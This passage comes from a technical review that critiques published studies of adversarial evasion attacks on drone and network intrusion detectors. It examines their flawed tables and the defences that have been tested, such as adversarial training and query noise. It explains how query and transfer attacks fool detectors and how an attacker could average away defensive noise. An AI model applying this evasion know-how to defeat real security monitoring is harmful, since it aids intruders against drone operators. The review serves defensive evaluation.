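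The detectors are small or heavily regularised. Besides the five-tree random forest described earlier, they include an LSTM with three layers of 32 units. Training randomly switched off 85% of these units at each step, leaving about five active per layer. The SVM's kernel is listed as linear in the settings but described as a radial basis function in the text. The difference matters for query attacks because a linear SVM has the same gradient everywhere, so an attacker would need to estimate it only once.

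The table gives the detection rate followed by the false alarm rate, both in percent. Aboelmagd and colleagues report FGSM and BIM together as "fast gradient-based" attacks.

| Detector | No evasion | Fast gradient (transfer) | Carlini-Wagner (transfer) | Boundary attack (query, labels) | ZOO (query, scores) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 94.4 / 0 | 8.5 / 0 | 9.2 / 0 | 9.1 / 0 | 9.2 / 0 |
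| SVM | 95.9 / 10.1 | 68.3 / 5.5 | 36.2 / 2.7 | 40.5 / 2.7 | 36.1 / 2.7 |
| Feedforward network | 99.4 / 0.3 | 76.7 / 13.2 | 80.8 / 26.5 | 89.8 / 0.3 | 47.5 / 0.7 |
| Convolutional network | 99.7 / 9.9 | 54.2 / 26.5 | 73.8 / 39.5 | 73.3 / 2.5 | 43.2 / 0.2 |
| LSTM | 99.6 / 0 | 68.6 / 4.2 | 34.8 / 0 | 39.3 / 0 | 32.0 / 0 |

Every detector caught at least 94% of ordinary intrusions, and every one fell below 50% under at least one evasion attack.

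Aboelmagd and colleagues conclude that query attacks reduced the detection rate by up to 67% more than transfer attacks did, but no comparison in the table gives that number. The largest difference between a transfer attack and a query attack on the same detector is 36.6 percentage points, between fast gradient attacks and ZOO on the LSTM. The 67% seems to be the drop in the LSTM's detection rate from 99.6% without evasion to 32.0% under ZOO, a comparison that involves no transfer attack.

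The next table shows how much further, in percentage points, the query attacks lowered detection. One column compares the average of the two attacks of each kind, and the other compares the strongest attack of each kind.

| Detector | Difference between averages | Difference between strongest attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| SVM | 14.0 | 0.1 |
| Feedforward network | 10.1 | 29.2 |
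| Convolutional network | 5.8 | 11.0 |
| LSTM | 16.1 | 2.8 |

Query attacks did clearly more damage to the feedforward and convolutional networks. Most of their lead on the SVM and the LSTM disappears when the comparison uses only the strongest attacks, and they did slightly less damage to the random forest.

The remaining lead of query attacks over transfer attacks comes entirely from ZOO, which needs the detector's numerical score. An outsider is unlikely to see that score. The boundary attack needs only the alarm, but on every detector it reduced the detection rate less than at least one transfer attack did. This weakens the researchers' argument that query attacks are both more damaging and more realistic.

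Limits on the number of queries and the size of the change may have weakened the boundary attack. It can run out of queries before it makes the change small enough. The published formula also forces every candidate within the size limit at each step, which could make the detector classify it as malicious again.

The ranking of the attacks also depends on the measure. The convolutional network had a lower detection rate under ZOO than under the fast gradient attacks (43.2% versus 54.2%), but a higher accuracy (71.5% versus 63.8%), because it raised many more false alarms under the fast gradient attacks.

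Aboelmagd and colleagues also conclude that deep networks are more robust than shallow models, but the support for this comes mainly from one very small random forest. The SVM results don't support it. The LSTM had a lower detection rate than the SVM under three of the four attack types, including ZOO (32.0% versus 36.1%), and the convolutional network did worse than the SVM under the fast gradient attacks.

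### A test set that does not fit the results

According to Aboelmagd and colleagues, the test set contained 50% benign samples, 25% ordinary intrusions and 25% evasion samples. Half of the malicious samples were then unaltered. Since the random forest catches 94.4% of ordinary intrusions, its detection rate should not fall below 47.2% even if every evasion sample gets through:

½ × 94.4% + ½ × 0% = 47.2%

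The reported rates are around 9%. The lowest is possible only if at least 91% of the malicious samples were evasion samples. Twelve of the 20 detection rates under attack are below the limit for their detector. The convolutional network and the LSTM read sequences, so an altered reading could hide ordinary ones near it, which might explain four of the twelve. The other three detectors classify each sample separately, so this effect cannot explain the remaining eight.

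The malicious samples in each attack column were probably all evasion samples, which would give fast gradient attacks a 31% success rate against the LSTM. If the stated mix applied to that result, the success rate would be 62%.

The false alarm rates also change between columns, although altering only malicious samples should not affect them. The convolutional network's rate was 9.9% without evasion, 39.5% under the Carlini-Wagner attack and 0.2% under ZOO. The researchers may have also perturbed benign samples, used different benign samples for each attack, or changed the detectors between tests. A detector with a higher alarm threshold flags fewer benign and malicious samples, so some of the intrusions missed under ZOO might not be due to evasion.

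The attack formulas start from benign samples, which suggests another possible explanation for why the random forest's detection rate fell to about 9% under four very different kinds of attack. If the researchers labelled the altered samples as malicious, the forest would appear to miss an attack whenever it correctly accepted a harmless record. One of the attacks, ZOO, may leave samples unchanged on such a forest, and a forest with no false alarms would accept an unchanged benign sample.

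The same explanation does not fit the feedforward network, which flagged 89.8% of the boundary attack's samples but only 0.3% of benign ones. Running each detector on the unperturbed starting samples would show how much of each fall the attacks caused.

The transfer results also depend on how the researchers matched the two feature sets. The public data used to train the surrogate have only 16 physical features, so at least 15 of the detectors' 31 features have no counterpart, and the surrogate cannot supply perturbations for them. Aboelmagd and colleagues do not explain how they handled the unmatched features or what kind of model they used as the surrogate.

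The perturbation budgets may also differ. FGSM and BIM use an *ε* of 0.5 per feature, which allows an L2 distance of up to 4.0 across 65 features. The formulas for ZOO and the boundary attack limit the distance to *ε* without naming a norm. If they use the L2 norm with the same *ε*, these query attacks could move a sample only an eighth as far, which would make ZOO's lead more impressive.

The transferred Carlini-Wagner attack left the LSTM with an accuracy of 67.4%. In the nearest white-box comparison, Richeson and colleagues ran the gradient-based version on data from the same testbed, and it left their LSTM at 76.3%. The white-box attack would be expected to do more damage, but here it seems to have done less. This is not evidence that transfer attacks are stronger than white-box attacks, because the two LSTMs differ in size and training, and the test sets probably contained different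 shares of evasion samples.

### The opposite ranking on network traffic

In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of AI Intrusion Detection Systems Using Automated Traffic Generation*, a study of ordinary network traffic, Aoudi and Al-Aqrabi found that transfer attacks did more damage than query attacks. They trained four detectors on the CICIDS2017 dataset, which has 78 features scaled from 0 to 1. They generated FGSM and PGD perturbations using a separately trained neural network and corrected implausible results, such as negative values and impossible combinations of connection flags.

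The table gives accuracy in percent at an *ε* of 0.03. The transfer tests used 20,000 network connections and the query tests 1,000. Accuracy without an attack differed by at most 0.6 points between the two samples, and the table shows the larger one.

| Detector | No attack | FGSM (transfer) | PGD (transfer) | HopSkipJump (query) | ZOO (query) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.9 | 80.5 | 80.5 | 81.7 | 94.9 |
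| Logistic regression | 96.1 | 74.4 | 75.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 98.2 | 71.0 | 35.0 | 92.1 | not run |
| Convolutional network | 94.1 | 72.5 | 80.5 | 83.3 | not run |

ZOO changed none of the logistic regression's decisions, mainly because its settings led it to use its queries poorly. It ran for ten iterations and tried four features in each, or about 80 queries at two per feature. Logistic regression is linear before its final conversion to probabilities, so an attacker with exact probabilities could recover all its weights from 79 queries, one for the original sample and one for each feature, and then compute a white-box attack.

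The study is also unclear about which model the query attacks ran against. The results section describes HopSkipJump as using the detectors' decisions, but in the method overview the surrogate also generates the HopSkipJump and ZOO samples. If the overview is right, all four columns show transfer attacks.

Aoudi and Al-Aqrabi contrast severe white-box damage from PGD with milder damage under realistic black-box conditions, but their study contains no white-box result because they computed the PGD perturbations on a surrogate model. PGD damaged the multilayer perceptron most, probably because the surrogate was also a multilayer perceptron.

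Many of the perceptron's errors under attack were false alarms. At an *ε* of 0.05, PGD reduced its accuracy to 30.8%. About 80% of CICIDS2017 is benign traffic, so the perceptron must have misclassified at least 60% of benign connections as attacks.

At an *ε* of 0.05, FGSM reduced the convolutional network's accuracy to 62.5%, while PGD reduced it only to 79.9%. In a transfer test, this may be because PGD's extra steps fitted the perturbation too closely to the surrogate. The same result in a white-box test would suggest a faulty attack.

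The random forest's accuracy was 80.49% under both FGSM and PGD at all three budgets tested. A detector that classified every connection as benign would also score about 80% on this dataset, so the forest may have missed almost every attack. Aoudi and Al-Aqrabi treat the result as strong robustness, but they do not report the forest's detection rate under FGSM and PGD, which would show how many attacks it missed.

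The share of malicious samples could explain why Aoudi and Al-Aqrabi's result differs from that of Aboelmagd and colleagues, who found the random forest to be the least robust detector. A forest that catches 9% of malicious samples and raises no false alarms has an accuracy of 54.5% when half the samples are malicious. When only 20% are malicious, its accuracy is 81.8%, close to what Aoudi and Al-Aqrabi found, so the forest could appear robust in their study while still missing 91% of malicious samples.

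The class mix also undermines their test on a second dataset, a day of traffic from CICIDS2018. Without any attack, the random forest scored 72.0%, the perceptron 67.4%, the logistic regression 8.0% and the convolutional network 3.6%. About 72.6% of this traffic is benign, so all four did worse than a detector that never raises an alarm. Random guessing between two classes would score about 50%, far above the 8.0% and 3.6% that Aoudi and Al-Aqrabi call near-random. Scores this low suggest a mistake in matching the labels of the two datasets.

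Perturbations from the CICIDS2017 surrogate changed the random forest's accuracy by less than 0.01 points and raised the accuracy of the logistic regression and the convolutional network. The researchers conclude that adversarial examples transfer poorly between datasets. That may be true, but the forest already missed nearly all attacks before the perturbations, so its detection rate could hardly fall further.

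## Defences and how far their results can be trusted

Aboelmagd and colleagues reduced the detection rate of every drone detector they tested to below 50% with at least one attack. The most common defence is to retrain the detector on disguised intrusions, and studies of this defence often report that detection recovers almost completely. Many of these studies tested the retrained detector against weak attacks, or only against attacks used in the retraining.

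### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for the parameters *θ* that give the lowest average loss *J* on recorded samples. Adversarial training looks for the parameters that give the lowest loss after an attacker has made the most damaging change the budget allows. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖η‖∞ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + η, y) ]

*E* is the average over the training samples. The inner maximum is an evasion attack, usually PGD. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the samples that the attack produces, with their correct labels. Developers repeat the attack after every update, because the updated detector may correctly classify samples that it misclassified before.

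For the toy detector, the inner problem has an exact solution. The worst change lowers the malicious sample's score by 2.5*ε*, so at a budget of 0.6 the score falls from 1.4 to −0.1 and the detector misses it. Suppose retraining raises only the constant in the score, from −0.5 to −0.3. The same attack then lowers the score from 1.6 to 0.1, and the detector catches the sample, but every benign sample that used to score between −0.2 and 0 now causes a false alarm.

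Ten-step PGD needs ten backpropagation passes to find the perturbation and one more to update the model, so training takes roughly eleven times as long. *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) reports a version that takes less computation, in which a second trained model supplies the attack. Either way, the extra computation happens before the flight, and the finished detector runs as fast as before.

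A model can also learn to resist the attack used to train it without becoming robust. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist for testing defences, warns that weak adversarial training can hide a model's gradients, which is called gradient masking. The hidden gradient can vanish, as in the earlier example, or point in a direction that is useless to an attacker.

Suppose retraining adds a ripple, 0.02 · sin(100(1 − x₁)), to the toy detector's score. The ripple never moves the score by more than 0.02, but at the malicious sample it changes the slope for the first feature from 1.2 to −0.8. FGSM now raises that feature instead of lowering it, and at a budget of 0.6 the score ends at about 1.35, far above the alarm threshold. The step that evaded the original detector still works, giving a score of about −0.11. An attacker can find that step again by querying the score with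 the first feature 0.1 higher and 0.1 lower, which gives an estimated slope of 1.3.

### Adding data or rejecting inputs

Some developers add generated data to the training set. A generator learns from recorded flights or attacks and produces similar samples. This can fill gaps in a small dataset, but unlike adversarial training, it doesn't select the samples most likely to fool the current detector.

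Other defences leave the detector unchanged and add a second model as a filter to reject suspicious inputs, as Panda and Guo did with their likelihood score. If the system treats a rejected input as an alarm, the two models' false alarms add up. A detector that flags 1% of benign samples and a filter that rejects 2% could raise alarms on up to 3%. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* therefore recommends plotting how the rejection threshold affects performance on clean data.

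### An autoencoder for GPS flight logs

*Adversarial Data-Augmented Resilient Intrusion Detection System for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Asif, Rahman and colleagues, 2023) combines generated data with adversarial samples. It predates SLEIGHT and is one of the earliest tests of evasion on drone telemetry. The detector is an autoencoder, and the data are flight logs from Whelan and colleagues, with features scaled from 0 to 1.

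The autoencoder has 21 inputs and hidden layers of 40, 20 and 40 neurons. Its narrowest layer is only one neuron smaller than the input, so the autoencoder may be able to copy abnormal samples almost as well as normal ones. The inputs also include a timestamp, which was among the important features for malicious samples in an analysis of individual decisions. The detector may therefore have partly learned when the attack flights took place.

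Without evasion, the detector was 93.8% accurate. FGSM with an *ε* of 0.1 reduced its accuracy to 73.46%, and PGD with an *ε* of 0.35 to 77.1%. Asif and colleagues then trained a GAN to produce samples for the autoencoder's weak points, where the reconstruction error was close to or above the threshold. A third version of the detector also trained on adversarial samples, as a regulariser (an extra term in the training loss).

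| Detector | Average detection, FGSM | Average detection, PGD | Lowest accuracy reported, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 26% | 63% | 1.6% |
| With generated data | 68% | 99% | 24.4% |
| With generated data and adversarial samples | 94% | 99% | 69.1% |

The averages cover a range of budgets, so easy tests at small budgets raise them. The lowest accuracies come from budgets of 0.5 or 0.6, at least half of each feature's recorded range, which is more than most attackers could use. Up to a budget of 0.25, the detector with generated data stayed above 99% accuracy under both attacks.

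The plain detector caught 63% under PGD and 26% under FGSM, although PGD, an iterative attack, should have done at least as much damage as the single-step FGSM. Asif and colleagues write in one passage that PGD hurt the detector more, which contradicts their results. *Critical Checkpoints for Evaluating Defence Models Against Adversarial Attack and Robustness* (2022) advises that an iterative attack is probably faulty if it fails to beat a single-step one.

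The PGD steps may have been too small. Ten steps of 0.01, for example, can move a feature by at most 0.1 from where it starts, even if the budget is 0.35. Asif and colleagues report neither the number of steps nor their size. The plain detector's accuracy kept falling under PGD, to 22% at a budget of 0.6, but a random starting point that moves further from the original input as the budget grows could explain that.

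The way they measured the error could also favour FGSM. The published algorithm compares the autoencoder's output with the original sample, but a detector in flight receives only the altered one. In the earlier example with two speeds, the altered sample evaded the detector with an error of 0.08. The published algorithm would compare the output, (0.6, 0.6), with the original sample, (1.0, 0.2), compute an error of 0.32 and count the intrusion as caught.

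The same algorithm would also produce false alarms. If an attack raised a benign sample from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.9), the autoencoder would rebuild it perfectly, but the reconstruction's distance from the original sample would again be 0.32. FGSM moves every feature by the full budget, so it would score well on this measure even without fooling the detector. If the code followed the published algorithm, much of the damage in the table consists of false alarms rather than missed intrusions.

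With features scaled from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker move every feature of every sample to 0.5. Benign and malicious samples then become identical, so no detector could classify both correctly. Yet the detector with both additions was 99.3% accurate under PGD at that budget. Unless almost all the test samples belonged to one class, PGD must have missed changes that would have caused misclassifications.

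The test set may indeed have been nearly all benign. Asif and colleagues report that accuracy on ordinary GPS spoofing rose from 94.76% to 99.57% while the false alarm rate fell from 5.23% to 0.42%. In both cases, the accuracy and false alarm rate add up to 99.99%, as they do for the detector with generated data alone. That happens if the test set contains only benign samples, if the detector's two error rates are equal, or if the "false alarm rate" is the overall error rate.

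The regulariser carries a risk specific to autoencoders. It trains the model to reconstruct adversarial samples well, and the detector accepts samples with low reconstruction error. This is harmless, even useful, for altered benign samples, but training on disguised intrusions would teach the detector to accept them too. The study does not specify which kind it used.

The study uses only FGSM and PGD attacks, so the regularised detector was apparently tested only on attacks it had trained on. The detector with generated data alone had trained on neither, so its improvement is better evidence about unseen attacks, though the doubts about the measurement still apply.

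### Defences tested on generated attacks

In *Robust Attacks Detection Model for Internet of Flying Things*, Gaber, Ali and colleagues (2025) combined real drone traffic with GAN-generated attacks and trained their models against FGSM, BIM and Carlini-Wagner attacks. They tested a random forest, a decision tree, an SVM and logistic regression on ECU-IoFT, which contains Wi-Fi traffic from a Tello drone, and on CICIDS2018, a general network dataset. The random forest did best, with an accuracy of up to 96.5%.

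In their abstract, they do not name any attack that they kept out of training. The three attacks they do name all need gradients, which a random forest does not have. The perturbations for the forest must have come from another model or an approximation, so the forest's accuracy does not show how well it would withstand HopSkipJump or an attack designed for trees.

Accuracy on ECU-IoFT is a poor measure of how well a detector works. Menssouri and Amhoud (2026), in *PrivFly*, reached up to 98% accuracy on this dataset with an ordinary random forest and neural network. The rarest attack, which sends commands through the drone's unprotected control interface, makes up only 0.05% of the traffic. When they added noise during training to protect privacy, the neural network missed all four test samples of that attack and still scored 97%. They also found that the network trained without noise relied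 partly on fixed device addresses, which would be of little use outside the laboratory.

Alhoraibi, Alghazzawi and Alhebshi (2024), in *Detection of GPS Spoofing Attacks in UAVs*, used 13 properties of the GPS signal, such as its strength and Doppler shift. The recordings came from a receiver on a moving car and on rooftops, as a substitute for a drone in flight. A convolutional network was 93% accurate and an LSTM 71%, so the researchers continued with the convolutional network.

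They then added between 8,790 and 10,976 GAN-made samples for each of three grades of spoofing. For the most sophisticated grade, average recall rose from 64% to 94%. By their counts, the second test also included the generated samples, which made up about 22% of the malicious total. Even if every malicious sample the detector missed was a real recording, it still caught 92% of the real ones. The generated data therefore seem to have helped with ordinary spoofing. The false alarm rate in this test rose from 2.3% to 3.8%.

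The evasion test is much less convincing. Alhoraibi and colleagues generated 2,000 samples imitating legitimate signals, all of which the detector should have flagged. It missed 748 before the defence and 32 after, so the attack success rate fell from 37.4% to 1.6%. The test had no benign samples, so a detector that always raised an alarm would have scored 100%.

It also involved no gradient attack, no queries and no perturbation budget. The generator turned six random numbers into 13 features using only linear layers, so all its outputs lie in a flat slice of the feature space with at most six dimensions. A detector trained on such samples could learn to recognise that slice. Alhoraibi and colleagues do not state whether the retrained detector was trained on output from the same generator. An attacker using a different generator might evade it far more often.

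### Misleading an attacker who probes

Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini, who had inferred a network detector's decisions from its response times and processor load, proposed a countermeasure in December 2025. In *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS*, the defence monitors the same side effects. When they change suddenly, it identifies the traffic features that deviate from normal and adds random noise to them before classification. The noise for feature *i* lies between −εᵢ and +εᵢ, where

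εᵢ = ε(base) + α · δᵢ

and *δᵢ* measures how far the feature has deviated. The more an attacker probes a feature, the less reliable the answers should become. The researchers tested this on a random forest and ordinary network traffic.

| Attack | Accuracy, before → after defence | Detection rate, before → after defence |
|---|---|---|
| Silent probing | 85.2% → 89.1% | 18% → 3% |
| Transfer | 25.5% → 61.5% | 95% → 42% |
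| Decision boundary | 17% → 90% | 10% → 1% |

Accuracy rose in all three tests, but the detector caught fewer attacks in each. The dataset contains 143,849 attacks among 1,314,720 connections, so a detector that never raised an alarm would be 89.06% accurate, which is the same as the result for silent probing. The defence apparently gained accuracy by suppressing false alarms and most correct ones. The researchers still describe the low recall as useful because the more reckless attacks remain detectable.

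Other figures conflict. The text gives the accuracy after the transfer attack as 89.1%, while the table of results gives 61.5%. The defence supposedly altered only 100 connections, but raising accuracy from 25.5% to 61.5% requires at least 474,000 changed decisions. When a random forest classifies each connection separately, noise in 100 connections can change at most 100 decisions. The boundary test used only 100 samples, and no mix of 100 samples gives both 90% accuracy and a 1% detection rate.

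The researchers did not test an attacker who knew about the noise. Such an attacker could repeat each query and average the answers. Averaging 100 answers reduces independent noise to a tenth of its original size. If the noise makes the detector miss attacks, an attacker could also trigger it deliberately.

Hiding the detector's score is simpler and does not reduce accuracy. It blocks ZOO but does not change the decision boundary. In the tests by Aboelmagd and colleagues, blocking ZOO would have helped the feedforward and convolutional networks but made little difference to the other three detectors, because other attacks damaged them about as much.

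A limit on queries would also slow HopSkipJump but not a transfer attack. It does little against an attacker who owns the same type of drone and can wait, reset it or buy another. Both measures are worth using on a drone, but developers should switch them off when testing how robust the model itself is.

### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

An adaptive evaluation assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works and designs the attack around it. Against a detector with a rejection filter, for example, the attacker would lower both models' scores together. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* also recommends checking that the attack itself is working. Besides looking for the signs of hidden gradients described earlier, developers should confirm the following:

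- Doubling the number of steps should no longer increase success.
- Success should rise with the budget and eventually reach 100%.
- The tests should include different kinds of attack, including one without gradients and one that sees only labels.

The large budgets are for exposing broken attacks, not for representing a realistic threat. The checklist is therefore compatible with the view of Khanfor and colleagues that tests of drone detectors should favour realistic, protocol-compliant evasion over theoretical extremes. A developer can raise the budget until the attack succeeds every time, then report the results at budgets an attacker could use.

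Image researchers have repeatedly published defences that fail these checks. *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) examined a defence whose developers reported that attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time, even when each pixel could be changed by up to twice its full range. An attacker allowed changes that large can replace the image entirely, so the developers' attacks must have been faulty. A better attack reduced the model's accuracy to 0%.

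Sabre is another defence. Its developers tested it against five well-known attacks but treated attacks designed against Sabre itself as out of scope. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) then broke Sabre by correcting one line of code.

A defence can still fail after its developers have tried to test it with attacks designed specifically against it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen published defences whose developers had attempted such tests. No single strategy worked against all thirteen, and the team concluded that such testing can't be automated.

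The table applies the main checks to the four defences.

| Defence | Attacker adapts to the defence | Attacks absent from training | Success approaches 100% as the budget grows | Kinds of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asif and colleagues | Partly: the algorithm attacks whichever model it receives | Only for the detector with generated data alone | No for PGD on the defended detectors | Two, both gradient-based |
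| Gaber and colleagues | Not stated in the abstract | None named | Not stated in the abstract | Three, all gradient-based |
| Alhoraibi and colleagues | No | Unclear | No budget | One generator |
| *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense* | No | Does not train on attacks | Not tested | Three, all black-box |

Other defences have the same gaps. Alatawi tested an ensemble on the attacks it had trained on, and Richeson and colleagues did not explain how they attacked their Transformer-LSTM ensemble. The abstract by Kabir and colleagues does not show whether they recomputed their attacks after retraining. Haroon and Ali, in *Ensemble Adversarial Training Based Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, did separate seen from unseen attacks when testing a network detector. However, three of their four attack methods (FGSM, PGD and an iterative method with momentum) are closely related, so holding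 out one of those would be a weak test.

### False alarms and computing power

Most flights face no attack, so a defence has to work on ordinary data first. Alhoraibi and colleagues report a false alarm rate of 3%. At two samples a second, that would mean about eight false alarms on an average flight in the UAV-SEAD dataset. In their design, the drone ignores a suspicious signal and waits for the next one, so isolated false alarms would do little harm, but they would be unacceptable in a detector that triggers an emergency landing.

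How much computing a detector needs depends more on its design than on adversarial training, which adds no parameters. The autoencoder of Asif and colleagues has about 3,400 parameters, or 14 kilobytes at four bytes each, and would fit on a very small processor. The convolutional network of Alhoraibi and colleagues has 573,377 parameters, or about 2.3 megabytes. They run it at the ground station and leave onboard use to future work, so their defence depends on the radio link. The December 2025 defence added about 6% to the detector's running time under silent probing and 3% under the transfer attack, measured on network traffic rather than on a drone.

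Ensembles and rejection filters need more computation because several models have to process each sample. Gaber and colleagues call their detector suitable for drones with limited resources, but their abstract gives no running time, memory use or power consumption.
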